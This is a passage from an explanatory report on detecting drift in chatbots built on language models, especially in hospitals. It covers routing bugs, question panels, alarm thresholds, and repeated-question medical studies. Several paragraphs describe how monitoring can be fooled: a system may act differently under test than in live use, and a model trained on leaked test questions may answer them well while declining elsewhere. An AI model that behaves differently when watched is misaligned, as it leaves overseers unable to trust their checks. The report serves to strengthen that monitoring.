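| Amazon Bedrock, peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google Vertex AI | Below 0.0004% | At least 749,000 |

The requests were not independent, because the routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. If a hospital had sent 2,000 requests in early August and each had been routed independently, at least one would almost certainly have reached a wrong server. If the routing had kept all 2,000 together, the chance would have been only 0.8%. An operator should therefore spread the requests over separate sessions and different times of day.

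Even when some test questions are certain to reach a faulty server, the test may not raise an alert. The summed test described earlier uses 100 yes/no questions, with twenty answers to each and a usual "yes" share of 90%. Without a change, its total typically varies by about 0.36. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all their "yes" answers become "no", the total rises by only 0.01. At 16%, the share in the worst hour, it rises by 4.1, which the test would easily detect. But if only one in ten of those requests gets a different answer, the rise at 16% is 0.04, and the test would miss the fault. Corrupted text is easier to catch because a program can scan every reply for unexpected characters. Anthropic added such a check after the incident.

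Anthropic's own evaluations missed the bugs for similar reasons. The company normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. The evaluations failed partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and their results were too noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Symptoms also differed between platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routing change. A hospital that tested only after announced model updates would have had no reason to test that day.

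The token-selection bug was the hardest to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround that engineers installed for a related problem in December 2024 had hidden the deeper bug until they removed it. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and it said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

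Short faults can also fall between two runs. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an Anthropic notice that some requests to Opus 4.1 got worse answers for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. To detect this fault, a test would have had to run during that period and reach an affected server. A weekly test at a random time would have had a 34% chance of running then, while a daily test would have run at least twice.

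Later reports from vendors describe similar faults. When users complained about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them. It also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so 100 random sessions would have had at most a 22% chance of including one. The investigation found no single large cause for the complaints.

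Public notices may do little to help an operator interpret an alert. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice of 27 October, initially listed three affected API components but no cause. It left unclear whether the answers had got worse or the service had only slowed down.

### Faults already in the baseline

If a hospital had accepted a system built on Sonnet 4 on 20 August 2025, its baseline might have included replies from the wrong servers. The comparison would have treated those replies as normal, and the repair might later have triggered an alert. If a chatbot has always given the same wrong answer, the comparison will treat that answer as normal too. Clinicians should therefore review the baseline once, at acceptance, which takes 200 judgements for a list of 200 questions, or more if the answers vary.

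A fault can also enter the baseline later if the monitor resets its baseline after each alert, as Stability Monitor does. If staff ignore the alert or can't explain it, the faulty answers become the new baseline. The hospital should keep the answers it originally accepted and compare new answers with both those and the current baseline.

### When the correct answer moves

When a guideline changes, comparing a chatbot's answers with the baseline cannot reveal that its advice is out of date. Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) found in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* that a vendor's updates do not reliably solve this. They gave three chatbots 12 multiple-choice scenarios about thyroid nodules and small thyroid cancers in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Endocrinologists on the team had identified the options that best fitted American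 and European guidelines from 2015, 2022 and 2023. In five scenarios, two options were equally acceptable.

| Chatbot | Answers that changed | Matched the guidelines in 2024 | Matched the guidelines in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Gemini | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Copilot | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Only some of the models reflected the 2023 guidelines. Two of Gemini's changed answers did not match the guidelines on either date, and one of ChatGPT's moved between two acceptable options. For both ChatGPT and Copilot, Effraimidis and colleagues count three changes towards the guidelines and two away from them. Those counts can't be right, because they would raise the total by one, not two.

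The vendors changed their models between the two dates, so the study does not show what happens when a model is left unchanged. The researchers also describe no repeat runs, so some of the changed answers may be due to chance. The study does show that a hospital cannot assume a vendor's next update will bring the model's advice into line with a new guideline.

The standard changed again later in 2025, when the American Thyroid Association published a new guideline, too late for the study to use. A hospital that had accepted one of these chatbots in March 2025 would then have had to check whether the answers it had approved were still right.

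Specialists don't always agree with the guidelines either. When 201 Greek endocrinologists answered the same 12 scenarios, ChatGPT's 2024 answers matched their most common choice in only two. For a 7 mm cancer with no sign of spread, the guidelines favoured monitoring over immediate surgery, but 47% of the endocrinologists would have removed the whole thyroid. A hospital therefore has to decide which authority its chatbot should follow. It can then record which guideline supports the accepted answer to each stored question. When that guideline changes, a clinician should reread the answer even though no alert has gone off.

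### Questions that the vendor has already seen

A stored question becomes less informative if it enters the training data of a later model. Wiese calls this "prompt contamination drift" and expects it to appear as a sudden, broad jump in performance. A hospital without reference answers could not distinguish that jump from any other change. The greater danger is that the chatbot may afterwards keep giving good answers to the familiar questions while it gets worse on others.

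Wiese kept his 240 prompts private until his study ended. He then published them so others could repeat the work, which makes them riskier to use for monitoring. Even a private list is visible to the services it monitors. Wiese had to send his prompts to the three services every week, and a hospital has to send its questions to its vendor. A contract can forbid the vendor to train on them, but the hospital can't easily check that the vendor complies.

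Staff can look for signs of leakage by holding some questions back. Suppose they draw 400 questions at random, ask all of them at acceptance, and then use only 200 for regular monitoring. After a later update, they ask the 200 reserve questions again. If 5% of the regular answers and 15% of the reserve answers have changed since acceptance, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). The regular questions no longer represent the rest, whether because of training or for some other reason. Staff should use the reserve sparingly because each use exposes it further.

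A cache can cause a similar error without any training. Some systems store their replies and return the same text when an identical request arrives. The monitor may then receive a reply stored in March while patients, who word their questions differently, get replies from the June version. Word-for-word identical answers at a high temperature are a warning sign. Staff should ask whether any layer of the system stores replies, and turn off caching for monitoring if they can.

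Systems may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use, even if nobody intends it. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the session bug of 2026, an internal experiment and a separate change to the display interfered. InfoQ adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the product from customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* raises the possibility that some providers might serve a lighter model at busy times, or choose a model according to the type of query. In the second case, a one-letter test prompt and a patient's long message might go to different models. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

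A model might also answer a test question differently because of its artificial style. In any of these cases, steady answers to the stored questions are not necessarily evidence that the system patients use is also steady. The hospital can check by having clinicians rate replies to stored questions and to similar live ones, without telling them which are which. If the live replies are clearly worse, staff should not rely on the stored questions until they know why.

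### Replacing questions without losing the comparison

Staff can fix a worn or narrow list by replacing its questions, but new questions have no earlier answers to compare against. If staff replace all 200 questions in the month when the vendor updates the model, they will have no shared questions on which to compare the old and new versions.

Staff can replace some questions regularly and still measure change against a baseline if they keep a permanent core. Suppose they keep 100 questions and replace the other 100 every month. They can always compare the core with its baseline, but using half as many questions makes the standard error of the estimated average change about 41% larger. The core questions can also still leak, and they keep whatever blind spots they had at the start.

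Rotation alone adds less coverage than it seems to, because a question first asked in July has no earlier answers that would reveal a change in June. The hospital can solve this by collecting baseline answers for a large pool of questions when it accepts the system. With 100 core questions and twelve monthly sets of 100, the pool would contain 1,300 questions, and collecting twenty answers to each would take 26,000 requests. If an update then introduced a lasting fault in 0.5% of questions, the chance of having asked at least one affected question would grow as follows.

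| Months after the update | Different questions asked | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 63% |
| 3 | 400 | 87% |
| 6 | 700 | 97% |
| 12 | 1,300 | 99.9% |

A fixed list of 200 would stay at 63%. These figures assume that the pool is a random sample of real requests and that every hit is noticeable. The rotation also shows the vendor most questions only twice, at acceptance and in their month of use.

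Sampling from live traffic provides the random questions that the coverage formula requires, and drawing a new sample each month keeps the set current with what patients ask. However, patients' messages contain private details, and removing those details may also remove what triggered a fault. The new questions also have no earlier answers to compare against. A hospital that runs its own model can put them to both the old and new versions, but one that uses a vendor's endpoint often can't.

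The hospital could instead ask each month's sample again the following month, so that every sample links two months. But errors add up along the chain. If each link has an independent standard error of one percentage point, the estimated change over twelve links has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That could hide a slow decline that a fixed core would reveal. The hospital should therefore keep the core even when it can sample live messages freely, and use the live sample in addition.

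Users can report faults that a fixed question set misses. In 2026 Anthropic said that users' feedback and reproducible examples had enabled it to identify and fix the Claude Code problems. OpenAI changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. A hospital should make reporting just as easy, but it can't expect the same results, because a patient who is wrongly told to rest at home may have no reason to complain, whereas a programmer notices when code fails. Clinicians therefore still need to read a random sample of live replies.

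## Question panels in hospitals and software services

A question panel is a fixed set of questions together with rules for how often staff ask each one, what counts as an alarm and who decides what happens next. Even with good questions, staff will not know whether the chatbot has changed if they vary its temperature setting between runs or overwrite last month's answers.

### A panel for the hospital chatbot

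In March, before patients can use the chatbot, staff assemble 200 questions. They draw 150 at random from messages patients have sent to the hospital's nurses, and 40 from smaller groups such as dialysis patients and people who take blood thinners. The last ten are critical questions, where a wrong answer could kill someone, including the one about the swollen calf. For each question, staff choose one yes/no point to record, such as whether the reply advises same-day care. Clinicians then read the chatbot's usual answer to each question, because any mistake they accept now will look normal later.

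How often to ask a question depends on its purpose. The 190 ordinary questions should show the average change, and for that a longer list is better than more repeats. Let n be the number of questions, r the number of replies to each, v the variance of the true change from one question to another, and w the variance of a single yes/no reply. The squared standard error of the average change between two runs is then about

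v/n + 2w/(n · r).

The second term depends only on the total number of replies, but the first shrinks only if the list gets longer. With 1,000 replies, w = 0.09 (a chatbot that says "yes" 90% of the time) and v = 0.04, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points for 50 questions asked twenty times each and 1.9 points for 200 questions asked five times each. Staff therefore ask each ordinary question five times.

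Critical questions need more repeats because even a rare bad answer matters. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of its replies about the calf, a sample of five replies has a 23% chance of including a dangerous one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. With 60 replies to each critical question, a run takes 1,550 requests. At 200 words a reply and the GPT-4.1 price used in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the output costs about $5, far less than the clinicians' time.

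Staff keep the full text of every reply, along with the time, the endpoint, the temperature and the versions of the prompt, the document store and any judge model. Without a record of how each run went, they could mistake a faulty or differently sized run for a change in the model. The owner of the public tracker *Did They Nerf Claude?*, which asks Anthropic's models 50 science questions twice a day, had to delete 27 rows of results. Six came from early runs with 200 samples instead of 50, and usage limits or partial failures had spoiled the other 21.

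To set the alarm limit, staff run the panel 20 times over four weeks while the vendor confirms in writing that the version has not changed. After each run, they count the ordinary questions whose majority answer differs from the accepted one. If the count averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a limit three standard deviations above the average is 10. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, weekly runs would exceed this limit by chance about once in seven years. Five trial runs would be too few because the estimated standard deviation would have an error of about 35%, compared with 16% for 20 runs. For critical questions, even one reply that contradicts the accepted advice goes to a clinician.

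From then on, staff run the panel every week and after every edit to the prompt. Harada also suggests running it after any safety incident, to see whether the system's behaviour has changed. In June the vendor installs its new version.

| Run | Ordinary questions with a changed answer | Calf replies that advise rest | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical run in March | 4 of 190 | 0 of 60 | Record the baseline |
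| 9 June | 23 of 190 | 9 of 60 | Repeat the run |
| 10 June | 22 of 190 | 7 of 60 | Send all questions about legs to a nurse |
| 17 June, with a new instruction in the prompt | 21 of 190 | 0 of 60 | Consider accepting the new version |

The repeat run rules out a passing fault. The records show that nobody at the hospital has changed the prompt or the documents, and the vendor's endpoint gives the same new answers when staff query it directly. Two clinicians then compare the 23 pairs of old and new replies without knowing which is which. They prefer the March reply in 12 pairs and the June reply in five, and they call the other six a tie. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time, so there is no strong evidence that the chatbot has got worse on average. But it would have told nine in 60 patients with a possible blood clot to rest at home, which is unacceptable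 whatever the average quality of its replies.

Sending patients to a nurse works only if someone has the authority to order it and the nurses have kept up their skills. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that staff who rely on a language model can lose the skills they need when it goes offline. They recommend that professionals regularly do the most important tasks without AI.

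The new instruction seems to have fixed the calf answer, but a failure rate of nearly 5% is still compatible with 60 safe replies, so staff ask the question another 300 times. If all of those replies are safe too, staff can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Clinicians approve the changed answers, and staff do another 20 runs to set new limits. The output from these runs costs about $100. Staff keep the March answers on file because a series of small changes, each acceptable at the time, could add up to a large one.

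### Ranking concepts by hardness

Harada's panel for patient-facing chatbots uses questions unrelated to medicine. On 25 March 2026, Harada ran 190 trials on ChatGPT 5.4 through the consumer interface, which didn't show the exact version or allow control over the temperature. Each trial named two items and asked the model to imagine them as solids of the same size, choose the harder one, and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Ten of the items were materials, from marshmallow to steel, and the other five were life, kindness, silence, justice and death.

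Harada turned the choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, the same model Wiese used to compare replies. Harada's θ measures how hard ChatGPT judged each item to be. The scale runs from marshmallow, fixed at 0, to steel, fixed at 100.

ChatGPT chose the same winner every time for the 64 pairs that came up more than once. It was more confident about pairs further apart on the scale (a correlation of 0.84). Switching between a clinical style in Japanese, a poetic style in Japanese and plain English reversed none of 36 pairs. When Harada changed the prompt family, meaning the broader framing of the task, three of 36 pairs reversed. A hospital that rewrites its panel's prompt could therefore wrongly blame the vendor for a change that the new prompt caused.

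A locally hosted model did worse on the same panel. It repeated its choice in 58 of the 64 pairs, and its confidence was less closely related to distance (0.41). It also ranked a polycarbonate sheet above steel and ranked the concepts below marshmallow. Harada treats these results as a warning that would call for review, not as a fair comparison of the two models.

The scores themselves deserve less trust than the choices. An earlier pilot had placed the same five concepts on a hardness scale.

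| Concept | Main run (95% interval) | Earlier pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 6.0 (−0.8 to 8.7) | 25.2 |
| Kindness | 13.7 (4.4 to 16.8) | 0.6 |
| Silence | 21.1 (12.3 to 24.1) | 50.0 |
| Justice | 75.9 (71.6 to 83.9) | 63.8 |
| Death | 87.2 (84.6 to 88.3) | 79.6 |

All five pilot scores fall outside the intervals from the main run, and life and kindness swap places. Different prompts or comparison items could explain these differences, but an operator who saw such a shift between March and June would have raised an alarm.

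The fitted scale reproduced every one of ChatGPT's choices, so the data determine only the order of the items. Widening the gaps between them always makes the observed choices more probable, and the gaps would grow without limit if the fitting method did not penalise large values of θ. The 11-point gap between justice and death is therefore partly a result of that penalty and the choice of pairs. For monitoring, counting reversed choices would be safer than tracking scores.

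A pair that the model decides the same way every time is probably far from a tie, so a small update is unlikely to reverse the choice. Prompts on the border between two answers are much more sensitive to small updates. If the 190 trials shared one conversation, the model could also have been consistent because it had its earlier choices in context.

These results have little bearing on clinical safety. The June chatbot could tell a patient with a clot to rest and still rank death above kindness, while a model that swapped silence and kindness might give the same medical advice. Harada accepts that hardness is an artificial measure without clinical validation and that a shift would be a reason for further tests, not proof of harm. The study took place in a single session, so it could not show drift over time or test whether the panel would detect it.

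The forced-choice format may be worth keeping with better questions. Harada proposes scales such as urgency, and a hospital could ask the system which of two patients needs care sooner. Twenty complaints make 190 possible pairs, the same number of trials as in the study. Clinicians could agree on the order of a few anchors, such as a blocked nose and crushing chest pain. If a swollen calf then moved towards the blocked nose on the scale, staff would know that the system was rating it as less urgent than before.

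### Monitoring by capability

A large hospital may use language models for dozens of tasks, and running a separate panel for each would soon overwork its staff. Kellogg and colleagues argue that the hospital should instead organise monitoring around general capabilities, such as summarising or translating, that many tasks share.

Critics of monitoring each task separately raise two objections. First, the approach assumes that accuracy will decline as it does in older medical AI. A sepsis model learns one task from one set of patients, so its accuracy is bound to fall as the patients change. A general language model never learned from the hospital's patients, so its accuracy may not decline in the same way. Second, one weakness can affect many tasks but cause too few errors in each for separate monitors to detect it.

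The first objection doesn't remove the need to watch the patients, since Kellogg and colleagues themselves expect language models to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict. The second objection is stronger, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital uses one model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions, and reviewers check 200 outputs of each kind every month. If the number with missing information rises from 4 to 9 in each task, a test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.16 for each one. Pooling the three tasks gives a rise from 12 to 27 in 600, with a p-value of about 0.015.

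Pooling the tasks can also hide a fault. If errors in discharge summaries rise from 4 to 14 and errors in the other two tasks stay at 4 each, the p-value is 0.016 for discharge summaries alone but 0.08 for the pool. A hospital would need to check both the pooled result and the result for each task.

The proposal lists ten capabilities in three families: transforming content, using clinical knowledge and controlling the system's own output. It names nine things to measure, including accuracy, tone, fairness between groups of patients and how often staff edit the output. Automated checks and judge models would screen outputs frequently, and people would review the flagged cases. Very high-risk tasks would keep their own monitoring. Smaller hospitals could use just basic safety checks and a manual review of sampled summaries.

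It is unclear whether a capability is stable enough to monitor. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, GPT-4's accuracy at counting happy numbers fell sharply with one instruction and rose slightly with another, although the task was the same. If results can differ this much within one task, a single score for "summarising" may be a poor guide to performance on discharge letters. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that one fix may not work for every task and that nobody has yet defined the alarm thresholds.

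They present no data, and their main example, in which three summarising tasks share a fault with long inputs, is hypothetical. A fair test would change a model on a known date and compare how quickly pooled and separate monitors detected the change. In the meantime, hospitals could easily adopt their suggestion to keep example inputs from every workflow. These would effectively be a fixed question set, which staff could use to check whether a fault is shared and whether a repair has worked.

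### Medical chatbots asked more than once

Several medical teams have put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly, mostly to find out whether patients and doctors could rely on it.

The longest of three recent studies, *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues, 2025), lasted six months. The researchers wrote 102 questions with correct answers from European guidelines and put them to ChatGPT-4 at the start, after 15 days and after 180 days. It got 47, 47 and then 50 of the 51 true/false questions right, and 46, 47 and then 43 of the 51 multiple-choice questions. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.862 and p = 0.471).

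Between day 15 and day 180, seven multiple-choice answers went from right to wrong and three went from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Ozturk and colleagues describe model drift, a stronger claim than their data support. They asked each question only once per date, so ordinary randomness could explain many of the changes, and they could not rule out unannounced updates.

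A four-day study of ChatGPT's answers about hard flaccid syndrome, a rare and poorly understood condition of the penis, could reveal even less about drift. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, Abdessater, Sawaya and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions to ChatGPT on 27 November and 1 December 2025, although they describe the gap as 48 hours. Urologists rated each reply on a four-point scale. The study reports that 14 of the 16 ratings stayed the same, but at least three must have changed, because the number of replies with the top rating rose from seven to ten. Agreement between individual urologists was also only fair (0.36 on the first date and 0.33 on the second, where 1 is perfect), so a changed rating need not reflect a changed reply. Two replies with the same rating may also give different advice.

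Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026) measured repeatability in *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*. They put 79 questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, five times each, using a new browser session every time. Two thoracic surgeons then judged together whether all five replies to a question would leave a patient with the same understanding. The replies met this standard for 76 questions with ChatGPT, 70 with Claude and 76 with Gemini, and the difference was not statistically significant. The surgeons scored only the first reply to each question for accuracy, so the study does not show whether the replies that differed were less accurate.

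All 1,185 replies came from a period of less than three weeks, so the study measured a chatbot's ordinary short-term variation, not drift. An operator needs that measurement as a baseline. To detect drift, researchers need a long gap between dates and repeated answers on each date, because single answers from March and September could differ even if the chatbot had not changed.

Labour is probably the main reason so few studies have both. Repeating the lung cancer study after six months would give the surgeons another 1,185 replies to read and delay publication by half a year. Ozturk and colleagues note that most earlier work on chatbots and bowel disease covered a single date. One exception repeated ten questions, but only over three days.

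### Daily trackers for software

Programmers have built panels that run far more often, because a computer can mark the answers. One of them, DailyBench, ran a version of the HELM Lite benchmark 20 times a day across its five models and stopped after 40 days because of its cost. Each run cost only 25 cents, but the schedule made the project expensive. A hospital that ran the same test weekly on one model would pay $13 a year. Anyone who wanted to revive DailyBench would also have to deal with the ageing software behind the benchmark, which went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

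Every day, the Margin Lab tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and uses software tests to check whether each solution works. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor to earlier coding benchmarks, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes the tracker's operators as saying they have no ties to model developers, and traces the project to Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults.

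Fifty tasks are too few to show much in a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the pass rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points before the tracker counts a daily change as significant. With a week's 350 tasks the threshold is 4.8 points, and with four weeks' 1,400 it is 2.3. The daily figure is close to what the standard formula gives for a pass rate p near one half:

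1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), or 13.9 points for n = 50.

In April 2026, Anthropic imposed a 100-word limit on Claude Code that lowered its score on one evaluation by about 3%. The limit lasted four days. In that time, a panel could have run 200 tasks, enough to detect a drop of roughly 7 points or more, so a 3-point drop would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

The formula treats every task as an independent coin toss with the same odds. If the tracker repeats the same tasks, the real variation is smaller than the formula implies. At the extreme, if Claude Code always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, its pass rate would not vary at all, and even one newly failed task would indicate a change. Comparing results task by task would then be more sensitive than comparing totals.

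The tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code and adds no other software. This suits users who want to know how the product performs today, but a fall in the score could come from the model or from the program around it. Other measurements help narrow down the cause. For example, if the assistant makes many more tool calls and solves fewer tasks, it may be trying one thing after another without success.

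Passing the tests is also an imperfect measure of good work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that had passed an older benchmark's automated grader. An update to the AI system could therefore make its code worse without changing the pass rate.

| Panel | Questions and schedule | What decides whether an answer is good |
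|---|---|---|
| Harada | 190 forced choices, one session | Nothing for the concepts; the materials have an expected order |
| Ozturk and colleagues | 102 questions on three dates | Answer key from guidelines |
| Abdessater and colleagues | 16 questions on two dates | Urologists' ratings |
| Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim | 79 questions, five times | Surgeons' ratings |
| DailyBench | A benchmark, four times a day | Answer key |
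| Margin Lab tracker | 50 coding tasks a day | Software tests |
| *Did They Nerf Claude?* | 50 science questions, twice a day | Answer key |
| Stability Monitor | 800 short requests every few hours | Nothing; it compares answers with a baseline |

Most of these panels therefore use questions that have reference answers. Their results are easier to interpret, since a lower score means worse answers to those questions, but they cover only work that somebody can mark. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology*, which describes a small public tracker, says that simple prompts catch large failures but may miss a subtler decline in harder reasoning.

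Hospitals could also adopt the software practice of sharing monitoring results. Leshin and colleagues publish Stability Monitor's results for anyone who uses the same endpoints, and Kellogg and colleagues propose a similar "monitoring commons" for healthcare. If thirty hospitals use one vendor's model, a single well-funded panel could monitor the endpoint for all of them. Each hospital would still have to test its own prompt and documents.

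### What regulators ask for

A panel alone is unlikely to satisfy regulators, who want to know how a system performs with real patients. Whether their rules cover the hospital's chatbot depends on what the vendor says it is for and whether the authorities class it as a medical device.

In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked the public how it should measure the real-world performance of AI medical devices. The request created no duties, but Kellogg and colleagues expect the agency's approach to include ongoing monitoring, with protocols for detecting drift in the model and the data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2026 report, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, describes obstacles to monitoring. The institute is not a regulator, and the report sets no legal requirements.

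The EU AI Act is stricter. Once its high-risk rules apply, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to monitor the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Kellogg and colleagues summarise the duty as tracking data, assessing performance, and finding and dealing with new risks. The hospital's panel would cover some of this duty.

| What a regulator may want | What the panel provides | What is still missing |
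|---|---|---|
| Detection of changes in the model | A weekly comparison with the baseline | Faults that no stored question triggers |
| Detection of changes in the data | Nothing | Monitoring of live messages |
| Evidence of performance | Accuracy on 200 questions, if clinicians keep the accepted answers up to date | Clinicians' ratings of a random sample of live replies |
| A response to new risks | Dated records of each alarm and decision | Reports of harm from patients and staff |

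The party that has a duty to monitor a system may also lack the evidence of a problem. Under Article 72 the vendor would have to monitor the chatbot, but in June the hospital found the dangerous advice about calves. A contract could require the hospital to report such alarms, and the vendor to investigate them and give notice before it installs a new version.
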